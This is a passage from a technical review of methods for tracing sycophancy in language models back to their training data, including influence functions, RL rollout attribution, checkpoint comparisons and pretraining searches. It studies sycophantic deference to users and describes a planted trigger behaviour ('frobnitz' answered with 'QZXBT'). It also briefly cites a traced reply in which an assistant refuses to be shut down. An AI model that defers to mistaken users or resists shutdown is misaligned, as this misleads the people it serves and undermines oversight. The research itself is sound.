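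Researchers who can't retrain the model may instead check whether different methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each. As described earlier, methods that use the same kind of information agreed moderately, while methods that use different kinds agreed little. This pattern was similar across model families and sizes.

They also tested how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when text embeddings were paired with shared words. Gradient-based and activation-based rankings of sycophancy data could therefore point to largely different examples.

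Even methods of the same kind are not always interchangeable. On a general instruction-tuning dataset, influence functions and a gradient method adjusted for the training algorithm predicted each other with only 56% accuracy, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets. Instruction-tuning data are also a likely place to look for sycophancy. The accuracy figures don't detect reversed rankings, which are the worst possible error for someone deleting data. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would still predict it perfectly.

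Some of the disagreement had visible causes. Keyword methods often matched repeated prompt templates. Methods based on gradients, activations and embeddings grouped answers by behaviour, and sometimes put safety refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. They might also group deference to a user with behaviour that is phrased similarly, such as apologising for a real mistake.

Two methods can share an error, so they can agree on a ranking that is wrong. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of method, and only retraining can determine which ranking better predicts the effect of changing the training data.

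### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on replies it generates itself, called rollouts. Training on each rollout changes the parameters, and the updated model generates the later rollouts. Removing one early rollout could therefore change all the later ones, and scores computed on a fixed dataset don't include this effect.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by studying one round at a time. In each round, the current model produces a batch of data and then trains on it, so the batch is fixed while the parameters change. They score each record by comparing its gradient with that of a target, such as the log-probability of a certain action. In a simple game, many of the most harmful records had a misleading training signal, such as a poor move marked as better than average. Removing harmful records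 in every round sped up training and raised rewards, including in RLHF for a language model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution to filter rollouts. These gains show that the scores can improve the next update, but tracing a finished model's sycophancy would require looking back over many rounds.

### BehaviorTrace

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution over a longer period with a planted cause. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies, or rollouts, to each prompt (here four) and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The planted behaviour was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Training started with ten supervised examples of this, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible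 for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An accurate attribution method should put the rollouts that received the bonus at the top of its ranking.

The bonus did cause the behaviour in a closely matched earlier experiment, where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of QZXBT on test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, had no effect.

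Nautiyal released the test as an open tool called BehaviorTrace. The table shows the main results for the three seeds of the main experiment. "Targeted" methods compare training gradients with the gradient of producing QZXBT.

| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision with one gradient per step, best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Precision with one gradient per step, gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
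| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| AUC for single rollouts after controlling for fluency, targeted method | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC for single rollouts after controlling for fluency, gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Cosine with a target from real responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Cosine with a constructed target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The targeted methods reached a precision more than four times chance, but they had only found the steps in which the model was learning something. Ranking by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. In GRPO, the four replies to a prompt contribute no gradient if they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained boosted rollouts tended to have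 large gradients.

Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method, including a random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance. All the rollouts in a step shared one stored gradient, so the methods could only rank whole steps, and even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using new replies from the checkpoint at step 100 because the training logs had not kept the text. He tested whether each method ranked replies with QZXBT above replies without it to the same prompt, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance. Fluency, the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply, separated the two kinds of reply at least as well as any gradient method. On seed 2 its AUC was 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the better of two targeted methods. Between 82% and 93% of replies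 already contained QZXBT, so a reply without it was unusual for the model. The same could happen with a model that already agrees with most mistaken users, because its sycophantic replies would also be its most fluent ones.

With fluency controlled, the results depended on the training seed. Gradient size clearly beat chance on seeds 0 and 2, and the targeted method did so on seeds 1 and 2. When the same seed 1 checkpoint generated a new set of replies, the targeted method's AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The confidence interval from a single set of replies did not account for variation between sets or between training runs.

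The three models also differed in how often they produced QZXBT, doing so on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts despite identical settings. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three independent runs would have a standard error of about 24 percentage points.

For all three seeds, the gradient of the trigger tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target taken from places where QZXBT occurred in the model's real responses, but not to a constructed target with QZXBT placed at the start of a reply. On seed 2, it pointed slightly the opposite way from the constructed target. A hand-written query such as "You're right, it's Sydney" might have the same defect if the model usually gives in later in its answer, after some hedging. Queries should therefore come from sycophantic replies the model wrote itself.

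An earlier version of the experiment kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens but left out the trigger. The corrected version compressed the whole gradient.

These results come from one small model, one algorithm and one artificial token. Nautiyal did not test EK-FAC, and ran the fluency-controlled test on single rollouts with only one targeted estimator. The explanation for gradient size depends on how GRPO scales rewards, so it may not apply to DPO. The token-level result may not hold for sycophancy, which can be spread across a whole reply.

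### Controls for a claim about sycophancy

Anyone who claims to have traced sycophancy to particular training examples should be able to provide the following:

- A retraining test in which changing the top examples reduces sycophancy more than the same change to random examples of similar length and source.
- Rankings by gradient size, by fluency and by a keyword search for phrases such as "You're right", all of which the attribution method has to beat.
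- The precision expected by chance and the highest precision possible in that setup.
- Queries taken from the model's own sycophantic replies, with different conversations reserved for measuring the result.
- Several training seeds and several sets of generated replies, with the variation between them reported.
- A comparison with a method that uses a different kind of information, including whether the two agree on which examples increase sycophancy and which reduce it.
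- Separate results for users who are right, because a change that makes a model disagree with everyone would also reduce measured sycophancy.

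## Finding the training stage at which sycophancy appears

A ranking can pass every check and still miss the cause of sycophancy, because it covers only the examples that the researcher scored. Influence functions don't support comparing the scores of pretraining documents, SFT examples and preference pairs against the final model to see which kind ranks highest. Testing the checkpoints saved between stages for sycophancy takes less compute, but the published results appear to conflict.

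### Why scores from the final model do not separate the stages

The influence formula contains one training loss and one Hessian, but a chat model's training has several of each. The DPO loss also includes a strength β that the developer chooses. Changing β changes the size of the gradient, and therefore the score, even if the data stay the same. So a document can score higher than a preference pair without having mattered more.

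A deeper problem is that fine-tuning can erase the effect of a pretraining example, as the one-parameter model shows. Suppose the model is pretrained on its first ten responses, six of which agree with the user, giving θ = 0.405. A developer then fine-tunes it on ten new responses, eight of which agree, until the loss on them reaches its minimum at θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Deleting an agreeing response from the pretraining data would lower θ to 0.223 before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would still end at 1.386.

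The influence formula gives a different answer. At θ = 1.386, the gradient for an agreeing response is −0.2 and the Hessian is 0.16, so the formula predicts that deleting the response changes θ by −(0.2/0.16)/10 = −0.125. It predicts the same change for an agreeing response in the fine-tuning data, which is close to the actual change of −0.134.

The prediction fails for the pretraining response because the final parameters do not minimize the pretraining loss, whose average gradient at θ = 1.386 is 0.2 instead of zero. Pooling the two datasets doesn't help. Fourteen of the 20 responses agree, so the pooled loss has its minimum at θ = 0.847, but training ended at 1.386. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection for real networks, which may forget part of what they learned in earlier stages, and adds that influence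 functions ignore when an example appeared in training.

Later training can also amplify the effects of earlier training. Suppose some forum threads raise the rate at which a base model agrees with false claims from 1% to 2%, and preference training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 20. The final rate is 29% with the threads and 17% without them. With the threads but no preference training, it is 2%. Removing the threads would therefore lower the final rate by 12 points, and removing the preference training would lower it by 27. These reductions add up to 39 points, more than the 29% total, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between the two stages.

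Grosse and colleagues limited their conclusions accordingly. Their influence scores for pretrained models indicate which documents helped a model become able to give a response before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

### Following an example's effect through later training

Unrolled differentiation tracks the effect of an example from the step that used it to the end of training. Suppose training uses example z once, at step k, with learning rate ηₖ and B examples per step. The example moves the parameters by −(ηₖ/B) ∇L(z, θₖ). Each later step j multiplies that shift by I − ηⱼHⱼ, where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. If z has weight 1 + ε, the final parameters θ_T therefore change at the rate

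dθ_T/dε = −(ηₖ/B) (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) ∇L(z, θₖ).

The shift fades in directions where the later loss curves upward, because each factor is slightly below 1, as in the toy model, and it grows where the loss curves downward, because the factor is above 1. The result for every stage is an effect on the same final model, so we can compare the effect of a document with that of a preference pair.

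The exact calculation needs the parameters from every step after k. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, instead divides training into a few segments, which can be the training stages, and uses only a handful of checkpoints (six in their experiments). As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE treats the gradients and curvature within a segment as statistically stable and independent. The long product then simplifies to a matrix exponential, which EK-FAC's directions make easy to compute. In a direction with curvature s, a segment of K steps at learning rate η has two effects:

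- It multiplies any shift left by earlier segments by exp(−ηKs).
- It multiplies the average gradients of its own examples by (1 − exp(−ηKs))/s.

For a long segment that converges, the second factor approaches 1/s, as in an ordinary influence function. In a flat direction it approaches ηK, so it stays finite without damping. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages.

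Preference training would make the method harder to use on a chat model. DPO compares the model's log-probabilities with those of the model it started from, so changing the SFT data also changes the DPO loss. The product above omits this change, so it would probably overstate how much of an SFT example's effect disappears during DPO. Scoring pretraining data would also take a lot of compute, because each additional checkpoint requires new gradients for every document scored.

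Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, use a shorter formula for two stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values θᵖ, and represent this by adding a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θᵖ‖² to the fine-tuning loss. If θᶠ stands for the fine-tuned parameters, and Hᵖ and Hᶠ for the Hessians of the two losses, the score of a pretraining document is

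−α ∇f(θᶠ)ᵀ (Hᶠ + αI)⁻¹ (Hᵖ)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θᵖ).

The two factors on the right give the change in the pretrained parameters. The matrix α(Hᶠ + αI)⁻¹ determines how much of that change remains after fine-tuning. In a direction with curvature h, the fraction that remains is α/(h + α). In a test of tracing facts, this method did better than an ordinary influence function.

However, the real fine-tuning did not include the penalty, so the researcher has to choose α. Bao and colleagues leave out the factor α and the minus sign at the front, which makes no difference when comparing documents with each other. The factor α does matter when comparing documents with SFT examples, because halving it nearly halves the surviving share wherever the fine-tuning loss is steep.

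Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, ask when during training an example matters. They compute Bayesian influence functions, which do not require a minimum, at a series of checkpoints. Their theory concerns transitions in which a model switches from one kind of solution to another. Midway through a transition, some sampled parameters belong to the old solution and the rest to the new one. If the old solution has probability π, the covariance between the losses on examples i and j contains the extra term

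π(1 − π) (μᵢ − μᵢ′)(μⱼ − μⱼ′),

where μ and μ′ are the average losses under the old and new solutions. The term is largest at π = 0.5, so influence can peak during a transition, and it can also change sign.

In a small network that learned the features of animals and plants, the influence of a training example changed during training. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. When Lee and colleagues removed an example for only a short period, the effect was largest if they removed it when its influence peaked. A document could similarly reduce sycophancy at one point in training and increase it at another. An influence score computed at a checkpoint applies to the model at that checkpoint, and the effect may not last through later stages.

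No published study appears to have applied any of these three methods to sycophancy.

### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Comparing checkpoints takes far less compute. A researcher gives the same test to the model saved after each stage and credits the change in its score to the stage in between. Yang and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and SmolLM3 comes from the company Hugging Face. They used three benchmarks:

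- **SycEval** asks 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions and counts how often a user's rebuttal moves the model from a correct answer to a wrong one. The eight rebuttals to each question range from simple disagreement to an invented citation. Half follow the model's answer and half come before the question.
- **The opinion test** uses Ethan Perez and colleagues' short biographies and counts how often the model takes the user's side. A score of 50% is neutral.
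- **ELEPHANT**, which Cheng and colleagues created, measures social sycophancy. The score averages four rates: emotional validation and indirectness in answers to requests for advice, validation of people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and acceptance of doubtful premises.

The table gives the scores as percentages. "Preference" means DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a related method, for SmolLM3.

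| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
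| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT came from Olmo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which added 11.7 points on the opinion test, compared with 2.2 from DPO. The 11.7-point increase is especially hard to trace because that stage's published data contain no replies.

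Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. The results support this for these models, but the 92% figure overstates the case because it includes agreement that the base model already showed and agreement that is not sycophantic. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. Counting only the excess over 50%, Olmo 3 had reached 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT, compared with 85% using the raw scores.

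The effect of SFT also differs between benchmarks. On ELEPHANT, SFT produced most of the increase. Olmo 3's base model offered emotional validation in 47% of its coherent replies to requests for advice, and the SFT checkpoint did so in 84% of all its replies, compared with 19% for people. The base model's figure is less reliable because only 36% of its replies were coherent. On SycEval, all three SFT checkpoints scored lower than their base models, although SmolLM3's score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during mid-training and then rose to 53.4% during SFT. The same mid-training raised SmolLM3's score on the opinion test from 71.4% to 96.1%, so a single stage can reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another.

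Average scores also hide some effects of preference training. DPO raised Olmo 3's ELEPHANT score by only 4.0 points, but the rate at which the model validated people judged to be in the wrong rose by 13.6 points, from 74.0% to 87.6%. On SycEval, DPO made the model 6.6 points more likely to give in on mathematics questions but 4.5 points less likely to give in on medical ones.

### Projection scores and the volume of data

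Yang and colleagues also scored samples of the training data by projecting them onto a concept direction for sycophancy, which they built for each model from 450 items of the opinion test. Zero is the average of all the data scored for a model, so values in the table can be compared only within a column. The preference figures are for the chosen replies. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so the Tülu 3 figure for pretraining comes from similar web and mathematics text.

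| | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Mid-training | 0.020 | −0.021 | No data |
| SFT | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| Preference training | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, but the preference data scored higher in Olmo 3 and the SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues argue that SFT nevertheless exposes a model to more sycophancy, because the model sees 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. Olmo 3, for instance, was trained on 2.15 million SFT examples twice and 260,000 preference pairs once. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

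These results are correlational, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so a high projection doesn't show that training on an example made the model more sycophantic. The direction may also partly reflect a friendly or personal style. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad", and the highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of mathematics word problems about invented people.

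The directions also varied in quality. Adding the direction to the model's activations raised a judge's sycophancy rating by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in Olmo 3. Subtracting it did lower Olmo 3's rating by 11 points. Ranking the datasets with the base model's direction instead of the final model's gave a very different order for Tülu 3 (rank correlation 0.18) but a similar one for Olmo 3 (0.91).

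Multiplying an average projection by the number of examples is also questionable. The zero point depends on which data the researcher pooled, and moving it would change the totals. Multiplying the negative average for pretraining by trillions of tokens would imply that pretraining had made the models much less sycophantic. One preference pair also doesn't have the same effect on the parameters as one SFT example, because DPO learns from the difference between the two replies. Chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three models, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average.

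### Why the results for Olmo 3 seem to conflict

Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled during DPO. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then disputed each answer in a user message. Their main test averaged the results over 11 challenges that don't suggest another answer, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." A supplementary test used six challenges that name a specific wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned for a wrong one.

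| Model | Challenge | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | No alternative named | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Wrong option named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 3 | No alternative named | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 | Wrong option named | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

This difference in format explains most of the conflict. In Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval, every rebuttal names a wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues' challenges did the same, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 already gave in almost every time, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. In both studies, Tülu 3 became less sycophantic during DPO, on SycEval and on both of Blank and colleagues' tests. The remaining difference is a large increase in one model, Olmo 3, under a kind of challenge that Yang and colleagues did not test.

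Models may adopt an answer the user supplies and abandon their own answer when offered no alternative as two separate behaviors. Olmo 3 had the first by the end of SFT and acquired much of the second during DPO. Blank and colleagues say that naming an answer does not affect their conclusions, because it raises every model's sycophancy rate and mostly preserves the order of the models. But it reverses the order of the three Olmo 3 checkpoints, so someone who had used only the supplementary test, in which the user names an answer, would not have suspected DPO.

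Even within the main test, the rate varied widely with the wording of the challenge, from 0% to 65% in the SFT checkpoint and from 0% to 92% after DPO. The rate rose for 10 of the 11 challenges and stayed at zero for the other, so the increase does not depend on one unusual phrase.

The query should therefore guide which data a researcher searches. If the user in the Canberra conversation says "No, it's Sydney", Olmo 3's preference pairs probably explain little of the model's reply, because the SFT checkpoint would usually have given in too. If the user only asks "Are you sure?", the preference pairs are a much better place to look.

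A training stage also combines a dataset with an objective. When Blank and colleagues applied ordinary SFT to the chosen replies from the DPO data, the sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, slightly less than half the increase from DPO. The rest of DPO's increase seems to depend on the contrast between chosen and rejected replies.

### Are base models already sycophantic?

The evidence about base models conflicts too. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and finished models from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without one of seven kinds of misleading cue. In one kind, the user suggests a wrong answer, which tests sycophantic agreement. Others, such as irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples, test a broader tendency to follow cues. A model's answer counted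 as a flip if it was correct without the cue but changed to the option the cue pointed to when the cue was present.

Four of the five base models rarely flipped. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the finished model. Gupta and colleagues also tested the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, Olmo 3's predecessor. Its flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two of its stages. This rise supports Yang and colleagues' emphasis on SFT, but the low rates in base models are hard to reconcile with their SycEval scores of 59% to 78% for base models.

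The format may again explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the same prompts as the finished models, and a base model may not respond to a chat format as it would to ordinary text. Yang and colleagues wrote the conversation out as plain text for base models. When the rebuttal followed the model's answer, they placed the label "Revised Answer:" before the model's next turn. That label implies that the answer should change, so it could make a base model look sycophantic when it is only continuing the document plausibly. The label can't explain the whole difference, because Yang and colleagues didn't use it when the rebuttal came before the question. The two studies also used different questions and models.

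Gupta and colleagues found signs that a base model's activations reflect a suggested answer even when the model does not follow it. They trained a probe on these activations to predict which questions the finished model would change its answer on. The probe's average AUC across four model families was 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when it did not. For five other kinds of cue, the average difference was only 0.03. Pretraining may therefore teach a model to represent what the user believes, and post-training may teach it to act on that belief.

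### Where one stage ends and another begins

A behaviour may not originate in the training stage where it first appears. Many of the SFT answers came from models that had already been through preference training. Judging by the dataset names, Qwen3-32B wrote the answers in several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets. It also wrote the chosen replies for nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. If both models learned sycophancy from Qwen3-32B's answers, someone comparing checkpoints would attribute it to SFT in SmolLM3 and to DPO in Olmo 3.

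As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which had lower projections than any of the three models' SFT or preference data. This is weak evidence about the upstream models, because it measures how sycophantic a preference dataset's text looks, rather than how preference training changed the models that wrote the SFT answers. A more direct test would have one developer's SFT and DPO checkpoints answer the same prompts, then fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on each set of answers. If the copy trained on the DPO checkpoint's answers became more sycophantic than the other copy, preference training would be an indirect cause of sycophancy that appears during SFT.

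Pretraining and SFT also overlap in the kinds of data they use. SmolLM3's mid-training and SFT data both include OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems with answers, and its average projection was 0.014 in both stages. The Olmo 3 checkpoint that Yang and colleagues call the base model comes after mid-training, so it had already been trained on instructions with answers.

Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception among the five families Gupta and colleagues studied: its base model flipped more often than the finished model, about 5,580 times versus 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of the text. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may have contributed to the base model's flips, but they can't test it by comparing checkpoints. Testing it would require retraining the base model without the text those earlier models wrote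 or selected.

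## Searching pretraining documents

Calculating a gradient for every document in a pretraining corpus usually takes too much compute, so researchers calculate influence scores only for a random sample or for documents shortlisted by a faster method. They then read the highest-scoring documents.

### Building a shortlist

The simplest way to shortlist documents is by the words they share with the query. Grosse and colleagues used a version of TF-IDF, a search formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones. If a corpus has C documents and c of them contain a word, the word's weight is approximately log(C/c). A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query's words that occur in it. They used tokens instead of words and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query.

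The table gives invented counts for four words from the Canberra conversation, in a corpus of 10 million documents.

| Word | Documents that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5,000 | 7.6 |
| Sydney | 50,000 | 5.3 |
| You're | 1,000,000 | 2.3 |
| right | 4,000,000 | 0.9 |

An article about flights between Sydney and Canberra scores 12.9. A thread about engine oil, in which one poster gives a correct answer and then replies "You're right" to an objection, is a much more likely source of sycophancy but scores only 3.2. All 50,000 documents that mention Sydney score higher than the thread, so a shortlist of 10,000 would exclude it.

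An embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A text encoder turns the query and every document into vectors, and the researcher keeps the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. This search could find a concession worded differently, such as "I stand corrected". But the vector for the Canberra conversation also reflects its subject, so texts about Australian cities might still rank first.

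Grosse and colleagues warn that a shortlist based on shared words excludes some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalizes from a text that shares few words with the query. Anthropic's summary of their work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes a test in which the researchers translated one query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the ten English sequences that had most influenced the original. These sequences also influenced the translated replies, more strongly in larger models. A word-overlap search with the Korean query would almost certainly have excluded all ten.

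A researcher can reduce this bias by leaving subject words out of the search, or by shortlisting documents by their projection onto a concept direction. Scoring a random sample alongside the shortlist also helps. If many random documents score as high as the shortlisted ones, the shortlist is missing many influential documents.

Random samples have to be large, so it helps to score many queries in one pass. Grosse and colleagues compressed query gradients to rank-32 matrices, which let them fit hundreds in memory with negligible error in the scores.

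### The first search at scale

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million random sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the shortlist did, and they scanned at least 10 million to be safe. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens contain about 5.1 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3.

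Their queries covered simple facts, mathematics, code, physics, famous quotations, translation, and an assistant playing the role of an AI with its own goals. None were about sycophancy. In the closest query, a user claims to have a condition that makes true statements seem false, asks for false answers, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber. The assistant is following an instruction rather than being sycophantic, because the user doesn't believe the answer or want it confirmed.

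The most influential sequences became more abstract as models grew.

| Reply being traced | Top sequences, 810 million parameters | Top sequences, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down | Unrelated texts with phrases such as "continue existing" | A novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay; a man close to death in a desert |
| The assistant rejects a trade-off between being helpful and being harmless | A comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom" | An article on designing objectives for AI systems |
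| The assistant names Justin Bieber as prime minister | Texts that mention Nickelback, a band named in the reply | Political satire, fake news and parodies |

The satire plausibly explains the comic tone and invented politics of the Bieber reply, but not why the assistant went along with the request. A search for the sources of a sycophantic reply could likewise find documents that explain its tone and content but not why the model was sycophantic.

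The influence scores had a heavy tail. For most queries, the top 500 scores in a scan of 5 million sequences followed a power law, meaning that sequences became rarer by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in score. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

Even so, no reply could be traced to just a few documents. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the training sequence would make the whole reply about 10% more likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence that scored above 1. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many sequences. If sycophantic replies follow the same pattern, deleting the ten highest-ranked documents would have little effect on them.

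A heavy tail also makes it hard to compare document types. For three queries, including the one about shutdown, the fitted curve had an infinite standard deviation. A few extreme sequences can therefore dominate an average, so a random sample might make advice columns look more influential than forum threads only because it included one extreme sequence from an advice column.

Word order also affected the scores. A sequence had a substantial influence only if the text resembling the prompt came before the text resembling the reply. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, one set of sentence pairs scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. A story that puts "She admitted he was right" before his objection might therefore score close to zero for sycophancy. Grosse and colleagues caution that this pattern may be a limit of influence functions, and that models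 could still learn across word orders in training.

To interpret the rankings, Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarize the top-ranked sequences for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but Grosse and colleagues had told them that the texts may have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. One worker linked a question about firing a bullet into the sky to a text about photography through the word "shots".

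The study left out supervised fine-tuning and preference training, although many of the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. It also scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Giving in to a user depends on what the user has just said, so the attention layers could matter for sycophancy.

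### Later searches

No published study appears to have traced sycophantic replies through a full pretraining corpus. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* lists earlier work that used influence functions to study reasoning, factual recall and generalization in language models, and applies them to grammar.

Even facts are hard to trace. *Under the Influence* cites work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used invented facts so that their source was known, and found that redundant documents and distractors both made attribution less accurate. Both are common on the web, where many threads contain the same kind of concession and "you're right" often appears when nobody has changed their mind.

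Results on reasoning may be a better guide to sycophancy. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Ruis and colleagues found that procedural knowledge in pretraining text drives reasoning. Deferring to a user is also a way of responding on any subject, so there may be no single statement to find in the pretraining data.

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALHARMBENCH*, used EK-FAC to trace harmful answers rather than sycophantic ones. Their benchmark contains 585 requests for help with harms such as censorship and propaganda. They traced the answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to 70 of these requests after harmful fine-tuning had broken its safeguards. An appendix mentions pretraining sequences, but the main text describes scoring the harmful fine-tuning examples, so this was not a search of a pretraining corpus.

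An example with instructions for starting a conspiracy movement ranked first for requests as different as a tour guide that conceals atrocities and a network of secret prisons. The example and both answers contain the phrase "you'll need to follow these steps", and the highest-ranked examples were generally lists. The scores may therefore reflect where the model learned the format of its answers rather than where it learned to comply with such requests.

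Two other approaches can cover more pretraining text but provide little information about sycophancy. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output. For "You're right, I apologise", it would find matches for a stock phrase, and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) warns against mistaking boilerplate for the influence of a specific source. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each example by how far it moved a model toward its final parameters. In 18 Pythia models, the most influential kinds of data changed during pretraining. However, these scores aren't tied to a query, so they can't separate sycophancy from everything else the model learned.

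In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced personas to web text. They used sparse autoencoders to find 23 features that, when amplified, made four chat models misaligned. For each feature, they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each document activated it. The documents came from an open corpus, used as a substitute for the models' private pretraining data. High-ranking texts included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion posts.

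Yang and colleagues came closest to searching pretraining text for sycophancy, by projecting samples of 3,000 to 4,000 documents per model onto their sycophancy directions. For every model, 0.0% of the pretraining documents (after rounding) ranked in the top 2.5% of all scored data, compared with 3% to 7% of SFT and preference examples.

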